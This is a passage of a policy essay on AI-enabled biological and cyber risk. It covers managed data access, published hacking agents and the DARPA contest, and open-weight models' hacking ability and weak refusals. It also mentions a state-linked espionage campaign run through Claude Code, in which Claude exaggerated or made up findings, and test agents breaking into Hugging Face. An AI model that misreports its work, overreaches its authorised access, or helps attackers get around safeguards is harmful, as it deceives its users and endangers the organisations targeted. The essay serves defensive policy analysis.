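Fairness between countries is another problem. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is building a managed-access AI system for pandemic preparedness. It says a key challenge is giving responsible users in every part of the world the data and tools they need, and it discussed this at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. If the rules favour well-known institutions, scientists in the places where outbreaks begin may be the last to get access.

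*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the data levels would have worked in the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But speed matters most at the beginning, when nobody knows whether an outbreak will become significant. So the exemption would have to apply as soon as people suspect that it will, and somebody would need the authority to grant it within hours.

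### Data that are already public

The most serious objection is that controls have come too late. Nobody can recall data from the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, and Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules only to newly created data. Their system would therefore do little to stop someone from using public data to fill the gaps in existing models.

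The proposal's value depends on how much new data will add to models' abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that genetic sequences alone reveal only part of how a virus behaves, and that laboratory results matter more for dangerous abilities. If that is right, much of the most sensitive information doesn't exist yet, and early controls could keep it out of open models. However, they admit that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses function. If larger models can generalise from sequences like this, the proposal's data levels will need revision. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* describes a similar doubt among experts, who note that design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

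The relevant biological data may also extend beyond dangerous viruses. The biosecurity researchers Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) that developers can combine large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms in ways that contribute to advanced abilities. A rule broad enough to cover those collections would restrict much ordinary biology, which Bloomfield and colleagues want to avoid. They also concede that the system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

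Imperfect data controls can still be useful, because they could delay the spread of an ability or make it more expensive. But a developer shouldn't assume that a model will permanently lack certain knowledge just because access to a new database is restricted, particularly if older data on the same subject are freely available.

### What is in place

Data exclusion is still voluntary. Evo 2's developers chose to exclude data, as did the developers of ESM3, a protein model that performs noticeably worse on virus tasks because its training data lacked viral proteins. Several developers of leading language models say they filter hazardous material, but when O'Brien and colleagues published their work in August 2025, none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. In February 2026, Pannu told Axios that there was still no expert-backed guidance on which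 data pose meaningful risks, so developers had to guess.

Some databases restrict access for other reasons. Users of human genetic data generally have to meet strict conditions, and GISAID, a database for influenza genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. These are useful precedents, but they aren't a system for deciding which data would make an AI model dangerous. In May 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) still described the US government's own biological data as fragmented and ungoverned, and proposed a single set of access tiers for all federal agencies.

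Managed access to tools has made a little more progress. In early 2026 Jaime Yassif, NTI's biosecurity expert, said its next step was to define the risk tiers clearly and build a platform to demonstrate the idea. OpenAI has since begun offering its life-science models to approved developers and government partners through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. On 2 June 2026 a White House executive order set up a channel for developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it is voluntary and covers cybersecurity. Trump and colleagues consider 30 days too short for biology, where assessing a model may take weeks or months, and want the review to end when specific safety work is complete.

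## Published hacking agents and what their authors withhold

A hacking agent is a scaffold that lets a language model search software for security flaws or break into computer systems. Researchers have published dozens of them since 2023, often with the code. Defenders need similar tools to find flaws in their own software before criminals do, so researchers disagree about how much to publish.

### How an agent finds a flaw

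Programmers have long looked for flaws by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and recording which ones crash it. Fuzzing is fast but can miss flaws that appear only under unusual conditions. A language model can read the code and suggest where a flaw might be, but some of its suggestions will be wrong.

An agent can check a model's guesses about flaws in a program. The model picks a suspicious piece of code and proposes an input that should trigger the flaw. The scaffold runs the program on that input and returns the result. If the program doesn't fail, the model revises its guess. The user only has to look at the cases where the program failed. Because these checks are so easy to run, even a model that is usually wrong can be useful.

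Big Sleep, built by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, is a defensive example. In 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers failed to find the same flaw by fuzzing, and that the affected version had not yet come out, so no users were at risk. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* highlights Project Zero's point that attackers keep exploiting variants of flaws that programmers have already fixed. Models are good at finding these variants because they can use the old flaw as a guide to what to look for.

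*A summer of security* (Walker, July 2025) reports that Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, before they could use it. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. But Google's threat analysts had given the agent a lead, so the case doesn't show what it would have found without help.

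### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, and their systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source software. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the software, most of them newly written so that the models could not have seen them in training.

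| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Most of these figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The improvement in patching may be partly due to a rule change. The final dropped the semifinal's requirement that a team prove a flaw existed before its patch could score.

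The seven teams together spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA's headline cost of about $152 per task is the average for a successful submission, and one flaw could produce several submissions from several teams. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw. That is well within the range of rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

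Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code of all seven systems and the contest records. They found that differences in reliability explained most of the gap in scores. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, scored 219.4. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team both did worse as the contest went on, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed team's system stopped working after its central computer ran out of memory. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method finds flaws best.

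Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models. It divided the work into small, well-defined steps and used a model only where conventional tools fell short. The company says its system found 28 flaws with 90% accuracy. Good scaffolding evidently helped mid-range models a great deal, but the contest can't show how much, because nobody entered the same models without it.

DARPA wanted the systems to reach defenders quickly, and the teams had agreed beforehand to make them open source. Four teams released theirs on the day of the results, and the other three were due to follow within weeks. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that finding and fixing flaws is currently slow and expensive, and that too few people have the skills to do it. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, added $1.4 million for teams that applied their systems to important real software. The teams had found 83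 more flaws by the time this extra round ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

An attacker could also use these systems to look for flaws. However, the contest mostly asked teams to prove a flaw with an input that makes a program misbehave, and turning that input into a working break-in can take much more work. It also gave up to six points for a patch and only two for proving a flaw, so the teams had good reason to work on repairs.

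### Attackers with scaffolds

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a scaffold built for cyberattacks. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state built it around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

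The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools and wrote its own code mostly to connect them to the model. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its claims. A defensive agent can test a suspected flaw by running the program, but it is much harder to check automatically whether stolen information is valuable.

Anthropic's account doesn't link the campaign to any published research agent. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that publicly available agents give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding. This is a good reason to worry about publication, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attackers used a public agent or whether those who did could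 have managed without one.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year and gave each a risk score out of 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. An attacker's technical skill, which counted towards the score, was only weakly related to the rest of it.

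The espionage group received the maximum score, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as wide a range of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffold, and expect scaffolds to increasingly separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest. That prediction rests mostly on one case. The score is also Anthropic's own measure of how concerning an account is, not of the damage done.

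Anthropic closed the espionage group's accounts and notified the targets, which it could not have done if the group had run an open-weight model.

### What 54 papers report

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined how researchers who build hacking agents write about the risks. They looked for papers whose main contribution was an agent that chooses and carries out attacks, and required each paper to report results from running its agent. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only solve hacking puzzles.

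Happe and Cito searched a database in June 2026 and found 215 candidate papers, of which 35 qualified. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, which the database covers poorly, so they also checked 186 later papers that cited either of two early ones, one of which was their own. This added 19 papers, for a total of 54.

They scored each paper on 11 points drawn from conference rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and the authors reviewed every disagreement.

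The review found that 57% of the papers mentioned that their agent could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The share rises to 33% if generic security advice is counted. Precautions to keep the experiment itself under control, such as running the agent in an isolated network, appeared in 91% of the papers, but they do not stop someone else from using the agent elsewhere.

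| What the paper reports about its code | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released it | 21 | 39% |
| Did not release it, but printed offensive prompts | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or restricted it for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing | 23 | 43% |

Researchers may leave out code because it's untidy, because they hope to sell it or because nobody asked for it, so the last row isn't evidence of caution. Papers that released code or prompts were also more likely to acknowledge possible misuse (70%) than those that didn't (44%).

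Only two of the 54 papers pointed out that better models would make their agent more dangerous. This is a serious omission, because users can often swap in a better model later.

Nine papers reported getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. For three other papers, the researchers did contact a developer about dangerous abilities they had seen.

These figures describe what researchers wrote, and some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. The review also can't include anyone who decided to publish nothing, so it may understate how much researchers withhold.

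Estimating harm from these figures is harder still. The review counts every paper equally, however well its agent works, and doesn't track who downloaded the code. Only one paper reported a new vulnerability, because most of the agents automate attacks that are already well known. Such an agent could still cause harm by letting unskilled people carry out those attacks or skilled people carry out many more of them. To measure that harm, researchers would have to compare attackers who have the agent with similar attackers who have only the older tools.

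### GPT-2 and the offence-defence balance

The argument about withholding AI research became prominent in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It then published the weights in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later.

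Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, to show that a malicious person could do the same and that withholding the original was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected that the delay was too long, because security researchers often wait only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides had relied too readily on comparisons with computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Many kinds of AI misuse have no such remedy. When criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will reduce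 security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, not the wider benefits of open science.

They recommend asking how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers benefit little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Those who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the work but not to discover it themselves. Defenders benefit if the publication tells them something new, enough people work on a solution, a solution exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it.

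### Applying the conditions to a flaw-finding method

A new method for finding software flaws is a borderline case because it is AI research aimed at software, which is relatively easy to repair.

State-backed groups would probably develop similar agents anyway, as the espionage campaign suggests. Lone criminals are less likely to, but they could run a finished agent that someone else published. A paper without code helps them less, although programming models have reduced the skill needed to rebuild a method from its description. Fuzzing Brain, the team that finished fourth in DARPA's contest, had AI write over 90% of its code.

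Defenders would benefit a great deal because they can apply the same knowledge almost directly. Software makers want to fix the flaws that attackers could exploit, and a fix usually exists. In DARPA's final, the systems themselves patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found.

The biggest difference between publishing a method and ordinary disclosure is the number of flaws. A researcher who finds one flaw can warn one company and wait for the patch, but a method can find flaws in thousands of programs, including ones its authors never tested, so they can't warn everyone. If it finds 200 flaws in a project whose volunteers can fix 10 a week, the fixes will take 20 weeks, and until then an attacker with the same method needs only one unfixed flaw. Some users will also install the patches late or never.

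The case for publishing is fairly strong where defenders can run the method first and distribute fixes quickly. It is weaker for agents that break into networks using known techniques, as most of those in Happe and Cito's review do. Network owners can use such an agent to test their defences, but the fixes are often already known, and the difficulty is getting people to apply them.

### Ways to publish less

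Researchers can choose among several options between full publication and silence, and can combine them.

| Option | Effect on attackers | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | They can run the agent immediately | Defenders get no head start |
| Delayed release | They have to wait or build their own | The delay is wasted unless defenders use it |
| Results without code | They have to rebuild the agent | Other researchers can't properly check the results |
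| Access on request | They have to pass a check or find a leaked copy | Someone has to do the checking, and little-known defenders may fail it |
| Prior notice to developers | Some flaws or model weaknesses are gone by publication | It can't cover flaws that people find later with the method |
| Outside review | Depends on what the reviewers recommend | Reviewers need expertise and some power over publication |

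If researchers give notice before publishing a hacking agent, software makers can fix the flaws it has already found, and the developer of a closed model can adjust its filters to recognise the agent's requests. Notifying model developers does little about agents that run on open-weight models.

Delaying publication works best when the developers of the affected software are also notified. A team could run its agent on the most widely used software, report the flaws, wait for the fixes and then publish. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it released Claude Mythos Preview early to selected partners, although it was controlling access to a model rather than a scaffold.

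Access on request has a precedent in Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built in 2019 to generate fake news so that they could study how to detect it. For several months, other researchers had to email the team for the largest version's weights, which the team then published. Starting with access on request gives authors time to see how people use the work before publishing it.

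### The case against withholding

The scientific objection to withholding code is that nobody can properly check the results without it. Someone who saw only the final scores in DARPA's contest might conclude that Team Atlanta's method was nearly twice as good as the runner-up's. Zhang and colleagues had the code and the logs, so they could show that crashes and full disks explained much of the gap. Restricted access for reviewers would partly meet this objection, but it would leave out researchers whom the authors don't know or don't trust.

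Another objection is that withholding hurts the defenders who most need help. A large technology company can build its own agent, while the volunteers who maintain a small open-source project probably can't. One answer is to run the agent for them, as Google does with Big Sleep on widely used open-source projects. But this protects only the projects the company selects, and somebody still has to write and review the patches.

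The most common objection to withholding a method is that attackers will rediscover it anyway, just as the Brown students reproduced GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the most capable attackers are only part of the problem, because many others could not reproduce the work. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They think each team should ask what it would want the whole field to do, because otherwise every team can justify its own release by pointing to the others.

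That is a good principle for a conference or a funder, which can apply it to many researchers at once. It is less persuasive for a researcher acting alone, whose restraint may achieve nothing if three similar agents are already on GitHub. The claim that attackers lack the skill has also weakened since 2020, because AI can now write much of the code. In METR's comparisons, specialised scaffolds did no better than simple ones, which suggests that withholding an ordinary scaffold may not hinder attackers much.

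But if an agent is easy to rebuild, honest researchers and defenders can rebuild it too, so they lose little when its authors keep the code private. Withholding matters most, for attackers and defenders alike, when the agent is hard to reproduce and much better than what is already public. Those cases justify outside review and a planned delay. For a student project that automates well-known attacks with a standard model, a short account of the risks and useful advice for defenders may be enough.

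### What conferences and funders require

The leading computer-security conferences have started to turn these concerns into rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six of them, and all six conferences reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply.

Of six security conferences, USENIX Security has the most extensive ethics requirements. Every paper needs a separate ethics section that identifies who could be affected, weighs benefits against harms and explains the decision to go ahead. Authors must describe how they reduced the risks or list the ones that remain. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section, but requires most of the details only in certain cases. CCS requires an ethics discussion only where a paper raises ethical concerns, and then refers authors to the USENIX rules. NDSS tells authors to anticipate the harms of both doing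 and publishing the research. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two of guidance.

Four of the six expect authors who discover a vulnerability to report it to the software's maker. This affects few hacking agents, since only one of the 54 papers found a new vulnerability.

Most of the 54 papers would have failed the stricter rules, and only 37% had a separate ethics section. But a paper could satisfy most of the requirements just by describing the danger. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask authors explicitly on what terms they will release their code and how defenders can protect themselves. They also want authors to consider how future models will change the risk, and to tell a model's developer about any ways they find around its safeguards.

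Conference rules also don't apply to authors who only post a preprint and their code. In the review, 68% of the papers found through citations released code or offensive prompts, compared with 40% of those from the database of published work. The papers found through citations were mostly preprints. The samples are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, but it suggests the rules may miss many of the agents people can download.

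Funders can set conditions before the work begins, when researchers have more reason to accept them. For example, DARPA required finalists in its contest to publish their systems. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes this requirement as part of the contest's emphasis on practical impact. A funder could also require a team to report the flaws its agent finds and allow time for repairs before releasing the code.

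## Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the United States response to open weights

How well a published hacking agent works depends on the model it runs on. For years the best models were closed, so their developers could watch for abuse. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that independent testers placed only a few months behind the leading American models at hacking. In July, testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. American officials could test both models but couldn't stop anyone from downloading them.

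### Four to seven months behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap in months. For each open model, the institute looks for a leading closed model with a similar score and counts the time between their release dates. It uses two kinds of test.

One test has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. The easiest need only a general technical background, and the eight hardest need at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

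The other is a set of simulated computer networks, in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. The main one, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs.

| Open model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
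| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes from these results that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the leading models at hacking when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than 7 months behind on the simulated network.

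AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also contain no defenders trying to stop the attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The difference matters for later misuse because a developer could fix a planning problem by training the model on harmless long tasks, without any material about hacking.

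AISI also made its estimate before any open model had matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. It says the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match those advances as quickly.

Open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus attempt therefore cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro attempts. Extra attempts help a model that succeeds occasionally, but not one that gets stuck at the same step every time.

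### What other testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. CAISI compares models by combining their results on many benchmarks into a single scale, on which a 400-point rise multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, for example raising a model's success rate from 9% to 50%.

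The overall comparison hides large differences between subjects.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into working attacks) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
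| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 is about as good as the closed models on science questions, but its score on ExploitBench is little more than half that of Opus 4.8. It also does relatively badly on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, so no developer could have trained on the answers. Z.ai had described the model as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming.

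The security company Irregular also ranked GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 but considered it less reliable. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

CAISI's tests contradict some press coverage that made GLM-5.2 sound stronger. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* said that the model matched Mythos-class models in cybersecurity. The evidence was a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 found 39% of the flaws and Opus 4.6 found 32%. Semgrep's test was narrower than CAISI's because it covered only one kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user has permission to see a record.

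In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to take full control (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten. With so few runs, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it a way in and told it to attack.

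The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does well on general benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that work. This may be right, but K3 would show the same pattern if its developer had paid little attention to hacking. Either way, the weakness comes from a lack of training, which someone else could provide later.

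### Refusals

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

CAISI's findings look more favourable to Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking questions CAISI asked it, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required building a working attack step by step and stated no malicious purpose. Both results make sense if the model responds mainly to how a request is worded. Attackers have no reason to state a malicious purpose, so the second result is a better guide to misuse.

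In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than American ones. CAISI ran all these tests on the model as Z.ai released it. It points out that people who run their own copy can remove the refusals, so the results show only how easy the unaltered model is to misuse.

### Why the lag at release understates the risk

A lag measured at release reflects how the weights perform with the training and software available that week. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and so probably underestimated them slightly. Later work on the GLM series suggests the underestimate can be large.

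Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) compares scaffolds on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an agent has to demonstrate a known flaw in a program. GLM-5.1, the previous model, scored 68.7% in Claude Code and 84.0% in Tencent's scaffold. Replacing it with GLM-5.2 added another 0.8 points. Tencent was testing its own product, and the Claude Code result appears to be Z.ai's, so differences between the set-ups may explain some of the gain. METR found no comparable advantage from specialised scaffolds on general tasks. But for this kind of work, someone who already had GLM-5.1 could apparently gain far more from a better scaffold than from the next model.

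Further training made a bigger difference. On 14 August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the new model entirely by fine-tuning the old one. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

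GLM-5.3's weights were public by late September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model could build complete, working attacks without human help, and puts it in the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

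The weights that AISI judged in June to be four months behind were the starting point for a much more dangerous model in August. Z.ai had advantages that outsiders lack, including its original training data and a team that knew the model well. Still, anyone with skill, computing power and suitable tasks could have started from the same public weights. A regulator who cleared GLM-5.2 on its June scores would have relied on premise 3 of the inability argument, that the model would stay below the dangerous level. Within two months, the regulator would have had good reason to doubt that premise.

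Closed models also improve after release, so later gains in open models don't necessarily shorten the lag. But if open and closed models get better at hacking by the same amount, the open ones still become more dangerous, even though they stay four months behind.

The lag also matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but had less than five months before a comparable open model appeared. The lag helps defenders only if they can use the closed model early and get the flaws repaired in time.

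### The case for open weights

Open models are useful to defenders as well as attackers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A defender might want an open model because a closed one may refuse to help a security team that urgently needs to study an attack, just as Claude Opus 4.7's refusals stopped SaferAI from finishing its tests.

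AISI describes more ordinary benefits of open models. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work and know that it won't change without warning. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. The low prices of open models also put pressure on closed developers. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with about $25 for Opus 4.8.

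A working draft from Educated Guesswork (2026) points out that anyone who uses a model has to trust whoever trained it, since a malicious developer could have taught it to misbehave. The draft therefore calls it critical for security that trusted developers offer both hosted and open-weight models. If American companies stopped publishing weights, people who need to run their own models would have to choose among the remaining open models, the strongest of which are Chinese.

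Finally, supporters say that open models have added little to what attackers could already do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites K3's failure to take full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks as a sign that the threat may be exaggerated. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to defeat the refusals of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an attacker who can do that has less need for an open model.

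### The case against

Critics begin with irreversibility, since nobody can recall published weights. AISI describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that Delangue's view of defence is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week but a hospital needs longer. Slow repairs also weaken the case for publishing hacking agents.

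Anthropic has moved closer to this position. It used to complain mainly about the theft of its intellectual property, but now names safety as its chief concern about open weights. Fasano and colleagues report that attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. They accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning in August about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Both companies sell closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones, which is a reason to check their evidence. The government tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 support Anthropic's claim that leading Chinese open models help build attacks without objecting.

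### Marginal risk compared with what?

An estimate of marginal risk depends on the alternatives used as its baseline. In their capability tests, AISI and CAISI switched off the developers' filters on American models to measure the most those models could do. That is the right way to measure a technical lag, but most attackers can use only the public versions, with the filters on.

Papadatos says that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on some hacking task the best closed model succeeds 60% of the time without its filters and 5% of the time with them, while an open model succeeds 30% of the time. The open model is half as capable as the closed one, but an attacker who can't get around the filters is six times as likely to succeed with the open model. If the attacker knows a reliable way around the filters, the open model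 doesn't improve their chances.

The marginal risk of an open model therefore depends on how well closed developers protect their models. FAR.AI's results suggest that some protect them poorly. Better safeguards on closed models would increase the marginal risk of an open model with the same ability, because attackers would have fewer alternatives.

Closed models account for much of the best-documented AI-assisted hacking, including the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, partly because their developers can see what customers do. When a criminal runs GLM-5.2 on a private computer, the developer can't see it, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

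*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of release instead of an all-or-nothing choice, with developers opening a model further as they demonstrate that it is safe. This makes sense for a developer willing to wait. But the evidence for publishing a model can be out of date by the time somebody fine-tunes it, as GLM-5.3 shows.

### Federal measures in 2026

The US government took several steps during 2026, but they mostly affected closed models. The pre-release testing in the executive order of 2 June was voluntary, so it could do little about a Chinese company that did not want to take part.

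On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Four days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. For a short time, anyone in the world could download Z.ai's model while Anthropic's customers could not use the company's best models, a contrast that *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* also draws.

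CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model's release. CAISI had downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as anyone could. Its later assessment of GLM-5.3 also came about a month after that model was announced. Defenders can learn from these tests what to expect, but the results come too late to influence the decision to release the weights.

In July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. Both accusations concern how Moonshot built the model. Even if they are true, punishing the company would not remove K3's weights from the computers of people who have downloaded them.

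The White House then introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain leading closed models for hacking risks. The Next Web reports that it does not cover open models so far. The exemption spares American open-weight developers a delay that their Chinese competitors don't face. But a review before release is most valuable for open models, because the developer of a closed model can still change it after release.

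Government action elsewhere has had similar limits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that, for biological, chemical and hacking risks, governments have mostly required developers to disclose information and have rarely required specific technical safeguards.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, which is why the June directive covered Anthropic's foreign users inside the country.

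The controls depend on someone being able to refuse to hand over the item. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if the government applies them at the right points. The table lists the main candidates for these points.

| Target | How far export controls can reach |
| --- | --- |
| American weights before publication | Far: the developer holds the only authorised copies and can keep them secure |
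| Use of an American model through a service | Some way: the provider can refuse customers, but has to know who they are |
| Advanced chips | Far for new sales, less for smuggled chips or computers rented in other countries |
| American weights after publication | Barely: current rules generally exempt published software and technology |
| Chinese weights after publication | Barely: the developer and most of the copies are outside American control |

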